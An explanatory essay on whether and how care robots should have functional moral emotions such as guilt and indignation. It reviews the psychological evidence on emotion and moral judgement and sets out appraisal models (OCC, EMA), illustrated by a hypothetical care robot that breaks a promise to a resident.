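# Emotion in a robot's processing of norms, and how it should affect what the robot does

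## Norms, emotions and the robot that must decide what to do next

Robots that work among people constantly encounter norms. A norm is a standard, shared by a group or set by an authority, for what someone must, may or must not do, such as keeping promises, knocking before entering, or not taking other people's money. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how to give machines moral capacities, have asked how a robot could represent norms and notice when somebody breaks one. They have studied emotion less, which is a little odd given its role in how people respond to norm violations. Someone who breaks a promise usually feels guilty, someone who watches a theft usually gets angry, and both feelings push the person to do something about it.

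Researchers disagree about whether a robot should have states that serve this function. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks it should, and in *Moral Emotions for Robots* he counts moral emotions among the components of ethical behaviour in a machine. The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz are more doubtful. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, they hold that a robot's lack of emotion would matter little to its moral judgements if it were sensitive to the right facts, though it might have to show some emotion when it expresses those judgements.

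### A late return and a purse

Suppose a care robot in a home for elderly people promises a resident that it will return in ten minutes. Another task diverts it, so it comes back late and finds that she has fallen. Later, a visitor orders it to hand over the resident's purse.

The example requires somewhat more than current robots can do. AIREC, a humanoid care robot from Waseda University and its partners, has moved a 15-kilogram dummy from bed to wheelchair in a laboratory with no human help, but its shoulders are too weak for a person of about 50 kilograms, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026). ABC News, in *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), called the helpful and lifelike home robot "still mostly a pipe dream", though closer than before. These limits don't matter much for the norms, because a robot can make and break a promise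 without being able to lift anyone.

The late return is a norm violation, an act or omission that a norm in force forbids. Handing over the purse would probably be another. A normative judgement is the further conclusion that an act was required, permitted, forbidden or blameworthy, and it takes more information. Malle and Scheutz list what people consult when they blame someone: what the agent caused, what it intended, and what it could and should have done instead. The robot broke its promise either way, but it deserves blame if it stopped to finish vacuuming a corridor and none if it was late because another resident was choking. If she fell two minutes after it left, the delay didn't cause the fall, though it did leave her on the floor for longer.

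Suppose a robot correctly concludes that it broke a promise without a good excuse and that someone suffered for it. That conclusion does not determine the outcome of action selection, the process by which a robot settles on one of its available actions. The robot can store the judgement as a true sentence and roll on to the next room. Malle and Scheutz see the same gap between judgement and action in people: young children detect plenty of violations but still have trouble working norms into their own plans.

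The robot should call a nurse because a woman is on the floor, even if it had never promised her anything. Because it broke a promise, it should also apologize, report the delay honestly to the staff, and take more care over its next promise. A robot that detects every norm violation could still fail to do any of these things.

### Rules, costs and affective states

The most direct fix is to program the robot with rules, such as "after breaking a promise, apologise and report it" and "never give a resident's belongings to anyone else". Staff can read the rules and predict what the robot will do. But the second rule fails when a resident has asked her daughter to fetch her purse. Each such case needs its own exception, and Malle and Scheutz, in *Learning How to Behave*, think it impossible to program the whole network of human norms in advance.

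Another option is to treat a violation as a cost. The robot gives each available action *a* a score,

score(*a*) = benefit(*a*) − *w* × violation(*a*),

where *w* is the weight on breaking norms, and takes the action with the highest score. Say that obeying the visitor is worth 2 points, that giving away someone's property counts as 1 unit of violation, and that *w* is 5. Handing over the purse scores −3, refusing scores 0, and the robot refuses. If the visitor is a paramedic and the purse holds the resident's heart medication, the benefit might be 20, and the robot hands it over.

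But the late return has already happened, so the calculation counts it equally against every option now open, and it doesn't affect which one the robot chooses. Designers can work around this by scoring an apology as a future benefit, but then somebody has to decide how large that benefit is, and how long it lasts, after each kind of violation.

An affective variable is a number or internal state in a machine that stands for the strength of an emotion. The robot's guilt, *g*, rises when the robot judges itself to blame, and rises more if the harm was serious. It fades with time or once the robot has made amends. While *g* is high, it can add to the weight *w*, raise the score of actions that repair the harm, or rule out some options. A single event then affects many later decisions, including ones the programmer never connected with late returns. Arkin has run a system of this general kind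 in simulation, for military robots, in which guilt changes later behaviour so that the harmful event is less likely to recur.

The arithmetic here is just a cost calculation with a memory, as a sceptic will object, and *g* and *w* are both numbers. It remains open whether combining the memory, the weights and the repair in one state, modelled on a human emotion, gives better behaviour than setting each separately.

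Any of these devices can also work before a norm is violated. In *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots*, Scheutz, Malle and Briggs (2015) want robots to anticipate violations and try to prevent them, and to be able to justify themselves when every option breaks some norm. When the other task came in, the care robot could have sent word that it would be late.

### Haidt's four classes of moral emotion

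Psychologists divide an emotion into components, and programming one requires at least two of them, appraisal and action tendency. Appraisal is the evaluation of an event against one's goals and norms, and it determines which emotion arises and how strongly. *Shame Withdraws, Guilt Corrects* takes from appraisal theory the point that the same bad outcome can produce very different emotions depending on what people believe caused it. An action tendency is the kind of behaviour an emotion prepares a person for, such as repair, withdrawal or confrontation. The emotion makes that behaviour more likely, but often the behaviour doesn't occur.

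Arkin uses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's classification of moral emotions. Haidt (2003), in *The Moral Emotions*, defines these as emotions that concern the welfare of society as a whole, or at least of people other than oneself. An emotion fits the category better if events that don't affect oneself can easily set it off, and if the behaviour it prepares helps others or upholds the social order. Fear is a marginal case because it mostly concerns one's own safety. Haidt also suggests imagining a perfectly selfish creature and asking which emotions it would lack. Such a creature would follow norms where it expected punishment for breaking them, but it would feel no guilt over a harm that only it knew about. A robot whose only penalty term is the chance of a complaint would be much like this creature.

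| Class | Emotions | What sets them off | What they prepare | In the care home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-condemning | Contempt, anger, disgust | Another's bad act or character | Anger: attack or demand redress. Disgust: break off contact. Contempt: show less respect | The visitor demands the purse |
| Self-conscious | Guilt, shame, embarrassment | One's own failure to meet a standard | Guilt: apologise and make up for it. Shame and embarrassment: withdraw | The robot comes back late |
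| Other-suffering | Compassion | Another's suffering | Help and comfort | The resident lies on the floor |
| Other-praising | Gratitude, elevation (being moved by another's goodness) | Another's good act | Gratitude: repay. Elevation: become a better person | A neighbour sat with her until help came |

Haidt's classes include emotions that lead people to ostracise others and take revenge, because these too enforce a moral order. He calls the scheme a Western researcher's best guess about his own culture, and notes that most Asian cultures have no separate words for shame and embarrassment. Anger is the only other-condemning emotion that drives people to put the wrong right, and guilt is the only self-conscious emotion that leads directly to helping. Guilt and anger are therefore the obvious candidates for a designer who wants an emotion to end in a useful action.

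### Guilt, shame, embarrassment and regret

Guilt is a feeling about one's own wrong act ("I did a bad thing"), and it typically comes with an urge to repair the harm. Shame is a feeling about being deficient oneself ("I am bad"), and it typically comes with an urge to withdraw. A designer who confused the two could build a robot that avoids the person it let down instead of trying to repair the harm.

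Emotion and behaviour are less closely linked than these definitions suggest. According to *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, guilty people want to make amends only if they consciously recognise their responsibility, and they can avoid doing so by playing down the damage or deciding that the victim deserved it. A programmer would presumably not build these ways of avoiding responsibility into a robot.

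Embarrassment needs a real or imagined audience. *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* adds that embarrassment is milder and briefer than guilt and involves less acceptance of responsibility. If only the robot knew about the delay, guilt would still make sense but embarrassment would not.

Regret is harder to separate from guilt, since both follow bad outcomes for which one is responsible. In *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2008) asked 50 people to imagine leaving their shoes in the bathroom at night, where either they or their mother then tripped over the shoes in the dark and broke a foot. On a scale from 0 to 10, guilt rose from 5.32 when the victim was oneself to 7.76 when it was the mother. Regret rose from 6.28 to 7.16, but this difference was not statistically significant. In a follow-up, people imagined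 that a bicycle, either their own or their mother's, had been stolen, and rated what they would want to do. The urge to apologise rose from 2.00 for their own bicycle to 4.64 for their mother's on a scale from 0 to 5, while the urge to kick themselves hardly changed.

The participants were students and other people on a campus, and they only imagined minor household accidents. Their guilt over breaking their own foot was also well above zero, so the boundary between guilt and regret is blurry. But the pattern fits the care robot well. If the robot takes a bad route and drains its battery, regret is enough. If the resident ends up on the floor, the robot has someone to apologise to, but a robot with only a general signal for "that went badly" has no particular reason to apologise.

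### Indignation and personal anger

Indignation is anger at another's norm violation, including one that harms a third party, while personal anger is about harm to oneself. If the visitor shoved the robot out of the way, a reaction to the shove would count as personal anger. Indignation fits the order to hand over the purse, because the purse isn't the robot's. Usage varies, though. *The place and role of (moral) anger in organizational behavior studies* ties "indignation" to personal offence and pride, and uses "moral anger" for anger on behalf of others.

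Psychologists have not settled whether bystanders are angry about the violation itself or about the harm to someone they care for. In *What elicits third-party anger?*, Landmann and Hess (2016) gave readers invented newspaper stories about financial advice and found that the readers' anger depended on how badly the adviser had behaved and not significantly on whether the clients lost their money. In *Will Moral Outrage Stand Up?*, O'Mara, Jackson and colleagues (2010) varied whether the participant or a stranger missed out on something pleasant, fairly or unfairly, and found evidence only of personal anger and revenge. They suspect that the power of moral outrage has been exaggerated. The difference matters in practice because a robot whose anger depended only on harm would not object to a violation that did no harm, such as handing over an empty purse.

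### Felt and functional emotion

A felt emotion is an experience, while a functional emotion is a state that plays an emotion's causal role in behaviour, whether or not any experience comes with it. If *g* rises after a blameworthy delay and makes the robot apologise and plan more carefully, the robot has a functional emotion, though a crude one. Most engineering claims about robot guilt concern functional emotion, and they leave open whether a robot would need felt guilt to be guilty in the full sense.

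Claims that a system has functional emotions also need evidence. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts that influence what Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that emotions in living creatures also reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, which the model's representations do not. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a system can also represent somebody else's emotion, such as a user's or a fictional character's. The care robot could represent the resident's anger accurately without being in any state resembling anger itself.

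### What people expect of a moral robot

Malle and Scheutz leave the nature of true moral agency alone. They ask which capacities ordinary people expect of one another, on the assumption that people will expect some of the same from robots, and they arrive at five elements of moral competence:

1. A system of norms. Human norms depend heavily on context, change as people watch each other, and form a loose hierarchy that runs from concrete rules up to values such as respect. The robot has to know that a daughter on an errand and a stranger are different cases.
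2. A moral vocabulary, with words for norms, for violations, and for responses such as blaming, excusing and forgiving.
3. Moral cognition and affect, which covers detecting violations and working out blame. About 75 percent of people think that Sharon acted intentionally if they hear only that she took a T-shirt out of a store without paying. If they also hear that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room, the answer should change.
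4. Moral decision making and action, in which norms guide and constrain the choice of what to do, and the agent can take past blame into account.
5. Moral communication. The agent criticises others and explains itself, with reasons for what it did on purpose and causes for what it did by accident.

*Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) presents an earlier version with four components, which included the vocabulary in the norms. The number of components matters less than the fact that a robot can be competent in one and not another. For example, it may judge well and plan badly. Malle and Scheutz suggest that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with some rights and obligations and as an appropriate target of blame, if they see in it a system of norms and at least one of the other four components.

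This is a hypothesis about perception, and it has some support, since people blame robots for violations both in written scenarios and after meeting them in person. An uncomfortable consequence is that residents could take a care robot for a moral agent because it knew the norms and apologised fluently, even if its action selection ignored the broken promise.

Malle and Scheutz give affect a modest role. They find no compelling evidence that moral judgement requires it, but they see a problem in how a robot expresses its judgements. A robot that says in a flat voice that a man deserves considerable blame for hitting a child could upset the person next to it, because people expect condemnation to be expressed with some emotion. They would look for caring in what the robot attends to, prioritises and helps with, and they see no need to build a special "caring state" inside it. That is a fair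 challenge to anyone who wants to program guilt. They would have to identify some behaviour that a good planner without guilt fails to produce.

Amanda Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, argues that, given what robots can currently do, it is more responsible to keep them out of situations that demand moral competence. This would be difficult in a care home. Staff could easily keep the robot away from purses, but they could keep it from making promises only if it never told anyone when it would be back.

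## What guilt and indignation do in people

Arguments for giving a robot guilt usually start from what guilt does in people, and they tend to treat two claims as one. One is that people need emotion to tell right from wrong, so a robot without it would judge badly. The other is that emotion makes people act on judgments they have already made. The second claim has better evidence, though some of the same research shows guilt and anger going wrong in ways that no designer would want to copy.

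### Whether emotion causes moral judgement

Avramova and Inbar (2013), in *Emotion and moral judgment*, order the possible effects of emotion on moral judgement by the strength of the claim. The weakest claim is that emotion follows judgement. For example, someone sees a theft, concludes that it was wrong and gets angry. A stronger claim is that emotion amplifies judgement, so an already angry person thinks the theft is worse than a calm person does. The strongest is that emotion moralises, meaning that disgust can make an act seem wrong even though it breaks no norm. They found ample evidence that emotions accompany moral judgements, but very little that emotions alone create them.

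In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argues that quick intuitions, including moral emotions, directly cause moral judgements, and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards, when somebody asks for a justification. He describes Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately call it wrong. They mention inbreeding, remember the contraception, suggest that the pair will suffer emotionally, remember that they didn't, and often end up insisting that they just know it's wrong.

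The evidence for this is correlational. Haidt and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Whether people said it would bother them to watch an act predicted their condemnation better than whether they believed it caused harm. But someone who thinks an act is wrong will probably also dislike watching it. Haidt criticizes a rival team for inferring causation from correlation, and the same criticism applies here. Other studies point the opposite way. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, describe one about a dinner guest who spits into a napkin, in which the belief that somebody was worse off predicted condemnation better than disgust did.

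Haidt's theory also depends less on emotion than people often think. He treats intuition as a fast kind of cognition, and only some intuitions as emotions. A robot that detected norm violations quickly and automatically would fit much of the model, even if it had no affective variable. Fine's *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* adds that a quick judgement may come from earlier reasoning that has become automatic.

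### Trolleys and brain scans

Most people would divert a runaway trolley onto a side track where it kills one person instead of five, but they would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Joshua Greene and four colleagues (2001) proposed that the thought of pushing the stranger sets off an emotional response that the thought of diverting the trolley does not. In each of two experiments, nine people responded to 60 dilemmas in a scanner. Brain regions that earlier work had tied to emotion were more active for "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge than for "impersonal" ones like the side track. People who approved of personal harm also took longer to answer, as if they first had to overcome a feeling.

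The delay in approving harm in personal dilemmas turned out to be an artefact. Some of the dilemmas offered no good reason for the harm, and almost everyone rejected those quickly, which made approval look slow by comparison. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted this correction from McGuire and colleagues but kept the theory that automatic emotion drives people to refuse such sacrifices and controlled thinking drives them to accept. Among other evidence, he cites patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead with a role in emotion, who accepted the sacrifice about five times as often as other people.

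That result comes from only six patients, and the region does much more than produce emotion. Avramova and Inbar list perspective-taking and valuing outcomes among its functions, so the patients may have had trouble combining several considerations. The patients also gave ordinary answers when the harm served no larger good, which they presumably couldn't have done if all moral judgement came from emotion.

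Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, criticize the method of labeling a refusal "emotional" and an acceptance "rational", then using those labels to show that two processes exist. If half the participants refuse and half accept, this might reflect two processes, but people answering at random would produce the same split, and so would a single process that often makes mistakes. They also point out that the 2001 scans compared kinds of dilemma, not the answers people gave. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* (2026) offers mixed evidence for Greene's theory. People who relied on weighing costs and benefits also reported more deliberation, as the theory predicts, but people who relied on rules reported relying less on intuition, which fits poorly with the idea that refusals come from intuition.

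### The disgust experiments

An experiment can better test whether an emotion affects moral judgement by inducing the emotion with something unrelated to the act being judged. Disgust suits this because filth can provoke it without anybody having done wrong, whereas anger normally involves a judgement that somebody has. In one experiment, people learned under hypnosis to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word, and then judged a transgression more harshly if its description contained the word. Other experimenters induced disgust with a foul-smelling spray or a filthy desk.

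Landy and Goodwin gathered 51 such studies, published and unpublished, with 5,102 participants. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference in standard deviations between the disgusted and control groups. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small.

| Studies included | Average effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Published only | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
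| Unpublished only | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published, corrected for missing studies | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

The correction estimates how many studies with disappointing results never reached a journal, and the effect disappeared when Landy and Goodwin applied it. Later studies mostly agree. An influential experiment with 57 people had found that a bitter drink made moral judgements harsher. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (2020) repeated it in 11 studies with 1,137 people and found little to no support. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports no direct effect among 1,412 people. Before the meta-analysis, the replication *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* had found no sign that washing one's hands softens judgement. *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* (2025) failed to confirm earlier reports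 that chronic stress pushes people towards rule-based choices.

These experiments remove what had looked like the best evidence that emotion drives moral judgement. But they tested only feelings unrelated to the act being judged, and they don't establish whether anger or guilt drives such judgements.

Cameron, Lindquist and Gray (2015), in *A Constructionist Review of Morality and Emotions*, found a general correspondence between moral judgement and emotion, but no exclusive pairing of particular violations with particular emotions, such as harm with anger or impurity with disgust. A robot that saw an angry face therefore could not safely infer what kind of norm somebody had broken.

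In *A Theory of Blame* (2014), Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe propose that people who blame someone ask first about cause and then about intention. If the act was intentional, they ask about the person's reasons; if not, they ask whether the person should and could have prevented it. People can start asking these questions without emotion. Human anger seems to depend on the same information. Avramova and Inbar report that people became less angry, though no less disgusted, when they learned that an offender had acted unknowingly. It therefore makes sense for a robot to work out blame first and set the emotion from the result. Even if human feelings sometimes come first, there's no good evidence that copying this would improve the robot's judgement.

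### How guilt leads to repair

The evidence that guilt changes behaviour is more encouraging. In *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez followed 476 jail inmates and found that those more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in the first year after release. Proneness to shame had no such overall benefit, partly because shame-prone inmates tended to blame other people. Guilt-prone inmates may, however, differ from the rest in other ways that make them less likely to reoffend.

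In *The Effects of Feelings of Guilt on the Behaviour of Uncooperative Individuals...*, Ketelaar and Au (2003) induced guilt in people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Writing about a guilty memory made people who had been playing selfishly cooperate more. In a second experiment, people proposed how to split a sum of money, and those who felt guilty after a selfish offer were more likely to make a generous one a week later. Ketelaar and Au explain that guilt works as information that leads people to weigh the future consequences of selfishness against its immediate gain. The week's delay is interesting for a designer because the feeling affected a new decision long after the original one was over.

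Feeling guilty doesn't always lead people to make amends. Zhao (2026), in *Guilt in Social Interaction*, had 121 people estimate numbers of dots alongside a supposed partner. If either made a mistake, the partner had to look at an unpleasant picture. People felt much guiltier when they alone had erred than when both had (*d* = 0.83). They were also more willing to look at the picture in the partner's place, but this effect was much smaller (*d* = 0.32), and they didn't have to follow through on the offer.

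Guilt also varied with how people expected the victim to react. In the same experiment, people whose guilt rose more when they alone were to blame also expected a larger rise in their partner's anger, with a correlation of 0.34. *Social Cuing of Guilt by Anger and of Shame by Disgust* reports experiments in Britain and Spain in which angry faces led to more guilt and less shame than disgusted faces. Zhao also describes earlier work in which unexpected forgiveness increased guilt, while unexpected blame reduced it and made the wrongdoer angry. So the same mistake can leave a person feeling more or less guilty depending on how the victim reacts. That may help people manage relationships, but it makes guilt a poor record of who did wrong.

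There is surprisingly little evidence for the textbook view that guilt makes people approach the victim and shame makes them withdraw. Zhao found only a handful of direct tests, often with ambiguous results. In some later studies, guilty people avoided eye contact, and guilt-prone people avoided partnerships in which someone would depend on them. In a second experiment by Zhao, with 185 people, Americans avoided their partner more when they expected the partner to be angry, while Chinese participants avoided the partner little either way.

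Amodio, Devine and Harmon-Jones (2007), in *A Dynamic Model of Guilt*, suggest that both tendencies occur, one after the other. They gave white American students false feedback that their brain responses showed prejudice against Black people. Guilt at first went with a drop in left-frontal brain activity, a kind of activity psychologists associate with approaching things. When the students could later read about reducing prejudice, the guiltier ones showed more of this activity and more interest in reading. On this model, guilt first interrupts what a person is doing and then, if a remedy is available, pushes them towards it. Quinlan and Cohen's objection to the trolley scans applies to the brain measure too, since activity in one region can mean several things, but the students' interest in reading is also consistent with the model.

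### Guilt at someone else's expense

Even when guilt leads to repair, someone other than the wrongdoer may bear the loss. Most experiments involve two people, so only the wrongdoer can give something up to help the victim. De Hooge and colleagues (2011), in *What Is Moral About Guilt?*, added a third person. Guilty participants gave more to the person they had wronged, but took the extra from the third person's share rather than their own. The effect appeared in several experiments that induced guilt in different ways.

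While guilt lasts, people attend to one victim and give less weight to everybody else's claims. This is a serious problem for the idea that guilt makes an agent more moral in general.

Guilt fails in a different way when the guilty person can do nothing for the victim. *When Guilt Evokes Self-Punishment* (Nelissen and Zeelenberg, 2009) reports two experiments in which guilty people denied themselves pleasures or penalized themselves only when they had no way to compensate their victim. Nelissen and Zeelenberg call this the Dobby effect, after the house-elf in the Harry Potter books who hurts himself whenever he disobeys. Self-punishment may show other people that the remorse is sincere, but it doesn't help the victim.

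### Anger on behalf of others

*Third-Party Punishment and Social Norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004) provides the standard evidence that people will pay to enforce a norm. One player had 100 points and could give some to a second player, who had none. A third player had 50 points and could spend them on punishment, with each point spent taking three from the first player. A selfish third player would spend nothing. Almost two-thirds of third players punished when the first player gave less than half, and they punished more as the split became more unequal. In related experiments, the people who had lost out punished much more strongly than onlookers did.

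The third player's motive for spending points is unclear, though. They might be indignant, dislike inequality, or want to look fair to the experimenter. These players also chose their punishments in advance, for every possible split. Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do Humans Really Punish Altruistically?*, tried to remove such features of the design. Victims still punished, but witnesses did not, and the witnesses' feelings looked more like envy of the unfair player's winnings than moral anger. People who only imagined the situation overestimated how angry they would be. O'Mara and colleagues also failed to find anger on behalf of strangers. Together, these results suggest that human indignation is a rather unreliable means of enforcing norms.

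Anger at one person can make people harsher towards another. Avramova and Inbar describe an experiment in which people watched a video of a man beating a helpless teenager and then judged four unrelated cases of negligent or reckless harm. Those who had heard that the attacker escaped punishment recommended harsher penalties for the unrelated offenders, and the angrier they were, the harsher the penalties. Anger had no such effect on people who had heard that the attacker was punished. In other work that Avramova and Inbar review, people who saw a moral conviction violated became more likely to steal or cheat.

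### What psychopathy shows about morality without guilt

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotion, little guilt or empathy, and persistent antisocial behaviour. It seems to be a natural test of how an agent behaves when it knows the norms but feels nothing about breaking them.

For a while the evidence suggested that such people don't properly know the norms either. Robert Blair (1995) compared ten psychopathic patients in British secure hospitals with ten other offenders there. He asked both groups about moral violations, such as one child hitting another, and conventional ones, such as talking in class. Most people think hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but talking wouldn't be. The psychopathic patients treated both as wrong whatever the teacher said.

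One explanation is that they could not tell the two kinds of act apart. Another is that a man held in a secure hospital has an incentive to call everything very wrong. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, made participants sort the acts into the two kinds, so that this strategy would no longer work. Among 109 prisoners, the total psychopathy score did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but some components of psychopathy did, as did IQ. Aharoni and colleagues conclude that the data are insufficient to infer that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong, which is more cautious than saying that their moral knowledge is intact.

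Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. They titled their study *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, but the dilemmas tested only whether the offenders knew right from wrong. That they don't care is an inference from how such people behave elsewhere.

Defenders of robot guilt can't quite use psychopathy to show that an agent who knows the norms but feels no guilt behaves badly, because psychopathic offenders are often also impulsive, bold and indifferent to punishment, and any of these traits could account for their crimes. A robot without guilt need not have any of those traits, and it has no selfish appetites unless somebody gives it some. The evidence does make it plausible that a mind can recognise norms and remain unmoved by them, so a designer has to find some way to make a robot act on the norms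 it recognises.

Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* raises the possibility that people need emotion to learn what is moral in the first place, and mentions Blair's argument that a weak fear response in childhood leads to psychopathy. If that's right, adults' moral knowledge may depend on feelings they had as children, even if their later judgements don't require emotion. Robots would not necessarily have to learn the same way.

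### The functions a robot might need

Guilt is most useful in these experiments for keeping a wrong relevant after the event, as it did for the people who made a fairer offer a week later. The care robot that came back late needs something similar if breaking that promise is to affect the next one it makes. It also needs the interruption that Amodio and colleagues describe. A robot that has just found a resident on the floor should stop its other task and find out what she needs before it apologizes.

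The robot does not need to put the woman who fell ahead of everyone else. A robot with a crude drive to make amends might sit with her all afternoon while her neighbour waits for a glass of water, much as de Hooge's participants paid one person out of another's share. The neighbour's needs should count as much as they did before the fall.

The robot's guilt should not depend on how angry the resident is. She may be too polite to complain or too confused to remember the promise, but the robot still owes her the same apology. It should still notice her anger, because it may reveal harm that the robot missed. If she dies and the robot can no longer make it up to her, it should tell the staff exactly what happened and check on anyone else it has promised to visit. Punishing itself, for example by refusing to recharge, would only leave the home with one fewer working robot.

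The robot needs the readiness to act that comes with indignation, even when a violation does not harm it, as with the visitor's order to hand over the purse. The norm and a judgement of blame can provide this readiness, and human bystanders are apparently not a very good model for it. The robot should also limit its reaction to the visitor who gave the order, and not be curt with the next person who comes in.

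In people, these side effects may be hard to separate from the functions of guilt and indignation. A feeling that lasts long enough to change next week's decision will also be present when something unrelated comes up. A robot can avoid this problem by recording whom it wronged, how, and what it still owes them, and consulting the record only where it applies. But as the record becomes more precise, it looks more like a list of debts, and it becomes less clear that the robot also needs an emotion.

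## How a norm violation is turned into an emotion

Since the 1990s, computer scientists have been writing programs that turn events into emotions, mostly for virtual characters that have to be believable. A care robot's emotions should also be correct, because a robot that blames itself for the wrong thing will apologise for the wrong thing.

### A worked example

The care robot promised to return in ten minutes, returned after 25, and found the resident on the floor. To get from these facts to an emotion, it has to take roughly six steps:

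1. Find the norm that applies, which is the duty to keep a promise.
2. Compare what happened with what the norm required.
3. Establish who caused the violation.
4. Ask whether that agent broke the norm on purpose and, if not, whether it could have foreseen and avoided the violation.
5. Estimate the harm.
6. Output an emotion and a strength.

Some invented numbers show how the steps fit together. If the agent broke the norm on purpose, its blame *b* is 1. If the violation was unintended,

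*b* = *f* × *a*,

where *f* is how clearly the agent could foresee that the resident would have to wait, and *a* is how easily it could have avoided the delay. Both run from 0 to 1. The strength of the emotion is

strength = *b* × (*s* + *h*),

where *s* is how serious it is to break this norm at all and *h* is how much harm the violation did, both on a scale from 0 to 5.

Suppose the robot agreed to vacuum a corridor before going back, knowing the job takes about 15 minutes. It meant to vacuum but not to break its promise, so the violation was unintended. It could foresee the delay (*f* = 0.8) and could have refused (*a* = 1), so *b* is 0.8. The resident fell two minutes after the robot left. She would have spent eight minutes on the floor even if the robot had kept its promise, and the delay added another 15. With *s* at 2 and *h* at 3, the robot's guilt is 0.8 × (2 + 3) = 4 out of 10.

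Changing a single input can change the emotion:

| Reason for the delay | Agent under judgement | *f* | *a* | *b* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot vacuumed a corridor | Robot | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | Guilt, 4 |
| The lift jammed with the robot inside | Robot | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | Regret, 3 |
| A porter who knew of the promise switched the robot off to free a socket | Porter | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | Indignation, 4 |

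In the lift, the robot had no control over the delay, so its guilt is zero. The resident still lay on the floor longer because the robot had left her, so the program falls back on regret and sets its strength equal to the harm, which is 3. Regret might lead the robot to avoid that lift in future. In the porter case, the blame and the harm are the same as in the corridor case, but the porter is at fault, so the result is indignation. Its strength is 4, but that doesn't determine how sharply the robot should rebuke him.

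A designer could defend other formulas, but the choice affects the result. If the program averaged *f* and *a* instead of multiplying them, the robot in the lift would have a *b* of 0.4 and a guilt of 2 over something it couldn't help.

### Acts and standards in the OCC model

Many emotion programs start from the OCC model, named after the initials of Ortony, Clore and Collins. Their book *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988) sorts emotions by what people are reacting to. People judge events against their goals, which leads to emotions such as joy and distress. They judge objects against their tastes, which leads to liking and disliking. They judge acts against standards, including norms. Someone who falls short of a standard feels shame, and someone who sees another person fall short feels reproach. Meeting a standard can lead to pride, and seeing someone else meet one can lead to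 admiration. Anger combines reproach with distress at the outcome.

OCC has no separate category for guilt. A programmer who implemented the model literally would therefore give the care robot shame about returning late, along with a tendency to withdraw.

*Blame on Them, Shame on Us* (Ferreira, Mascarenhas and colleagues, AAMAS 2013) joins the OCC model of emotion to a component that recognises norms, and is intended for virtual characters. The normative component constantly checks whether the situation calls for a character to take on a social role. Each role comes with norms that become active under certain conditions. Whether the character follows an active norm or pursues its own goals, it keeps the norm in memory and compares it with the state of the world after each action. When it finds a violation, the emotional component outputs shame if the violator is the character itself or someone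 it likes or respects, and reproach otherwise. The emotion's strength depends on the importance of the norm and the relationship between the characters.

Ferreira and colleagues left it to future work to test whether people's emotions follow this pattern. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) have since provided some relevant evidence in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, which asked 871 online participants how people would react to everyday norm violations. Shame, guilt and embarrassment made up 39 percent of the expected emotions when the observers were the violator's family or close friends, against about 20 percent when they were strangers. Anger, contempt and disgust made up 47 percent for family and close friends and 65 percent for strangers. So a close relationship shifts the expected emotions in the direction that Ferreira and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't simply replace reproach with shame.

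It's also doubtful that a care robot should copy this. If the robot "liked" a nurse and saw her take money from a resident's purse, the model would output shame, but the resident needs the robot to object.

A more basic problem is that this rule for choosing an emotion depends only on who broke the norm and how the observer is related to them. Ferreira and colleagues mention that agents may break norms by choice or for lack of resources, but their rule assigns the same emotion in both cases. The robot in the jammed lift would have the same emotion as the robot that went off to vacuum.

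### Continuous appraisal in EMA

*EMA* (Marsella and Gratch, 2009) describes a program that handles blame in more detail. The program, whose name is short for Emotion and Adaptation, takes into account who caused an event, what that agent intended and knew beforehand, and whether a third party coerced that agent. It can also separate intending an act from intending its effects, the distinction the vacuuming robot needs.

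An agent running EMA keeps a representation of its situation, including past events, the current state of the world, its plans, and the probabilities and preferences attached to them. Perception and reasoning update this representation, sometimes slowly. Appraisal reads it without changing it, using quick checks that all run at once. These checks cover, among other things, how desirable and how likely an event is, who is to blame for it, and how much control the agent has.

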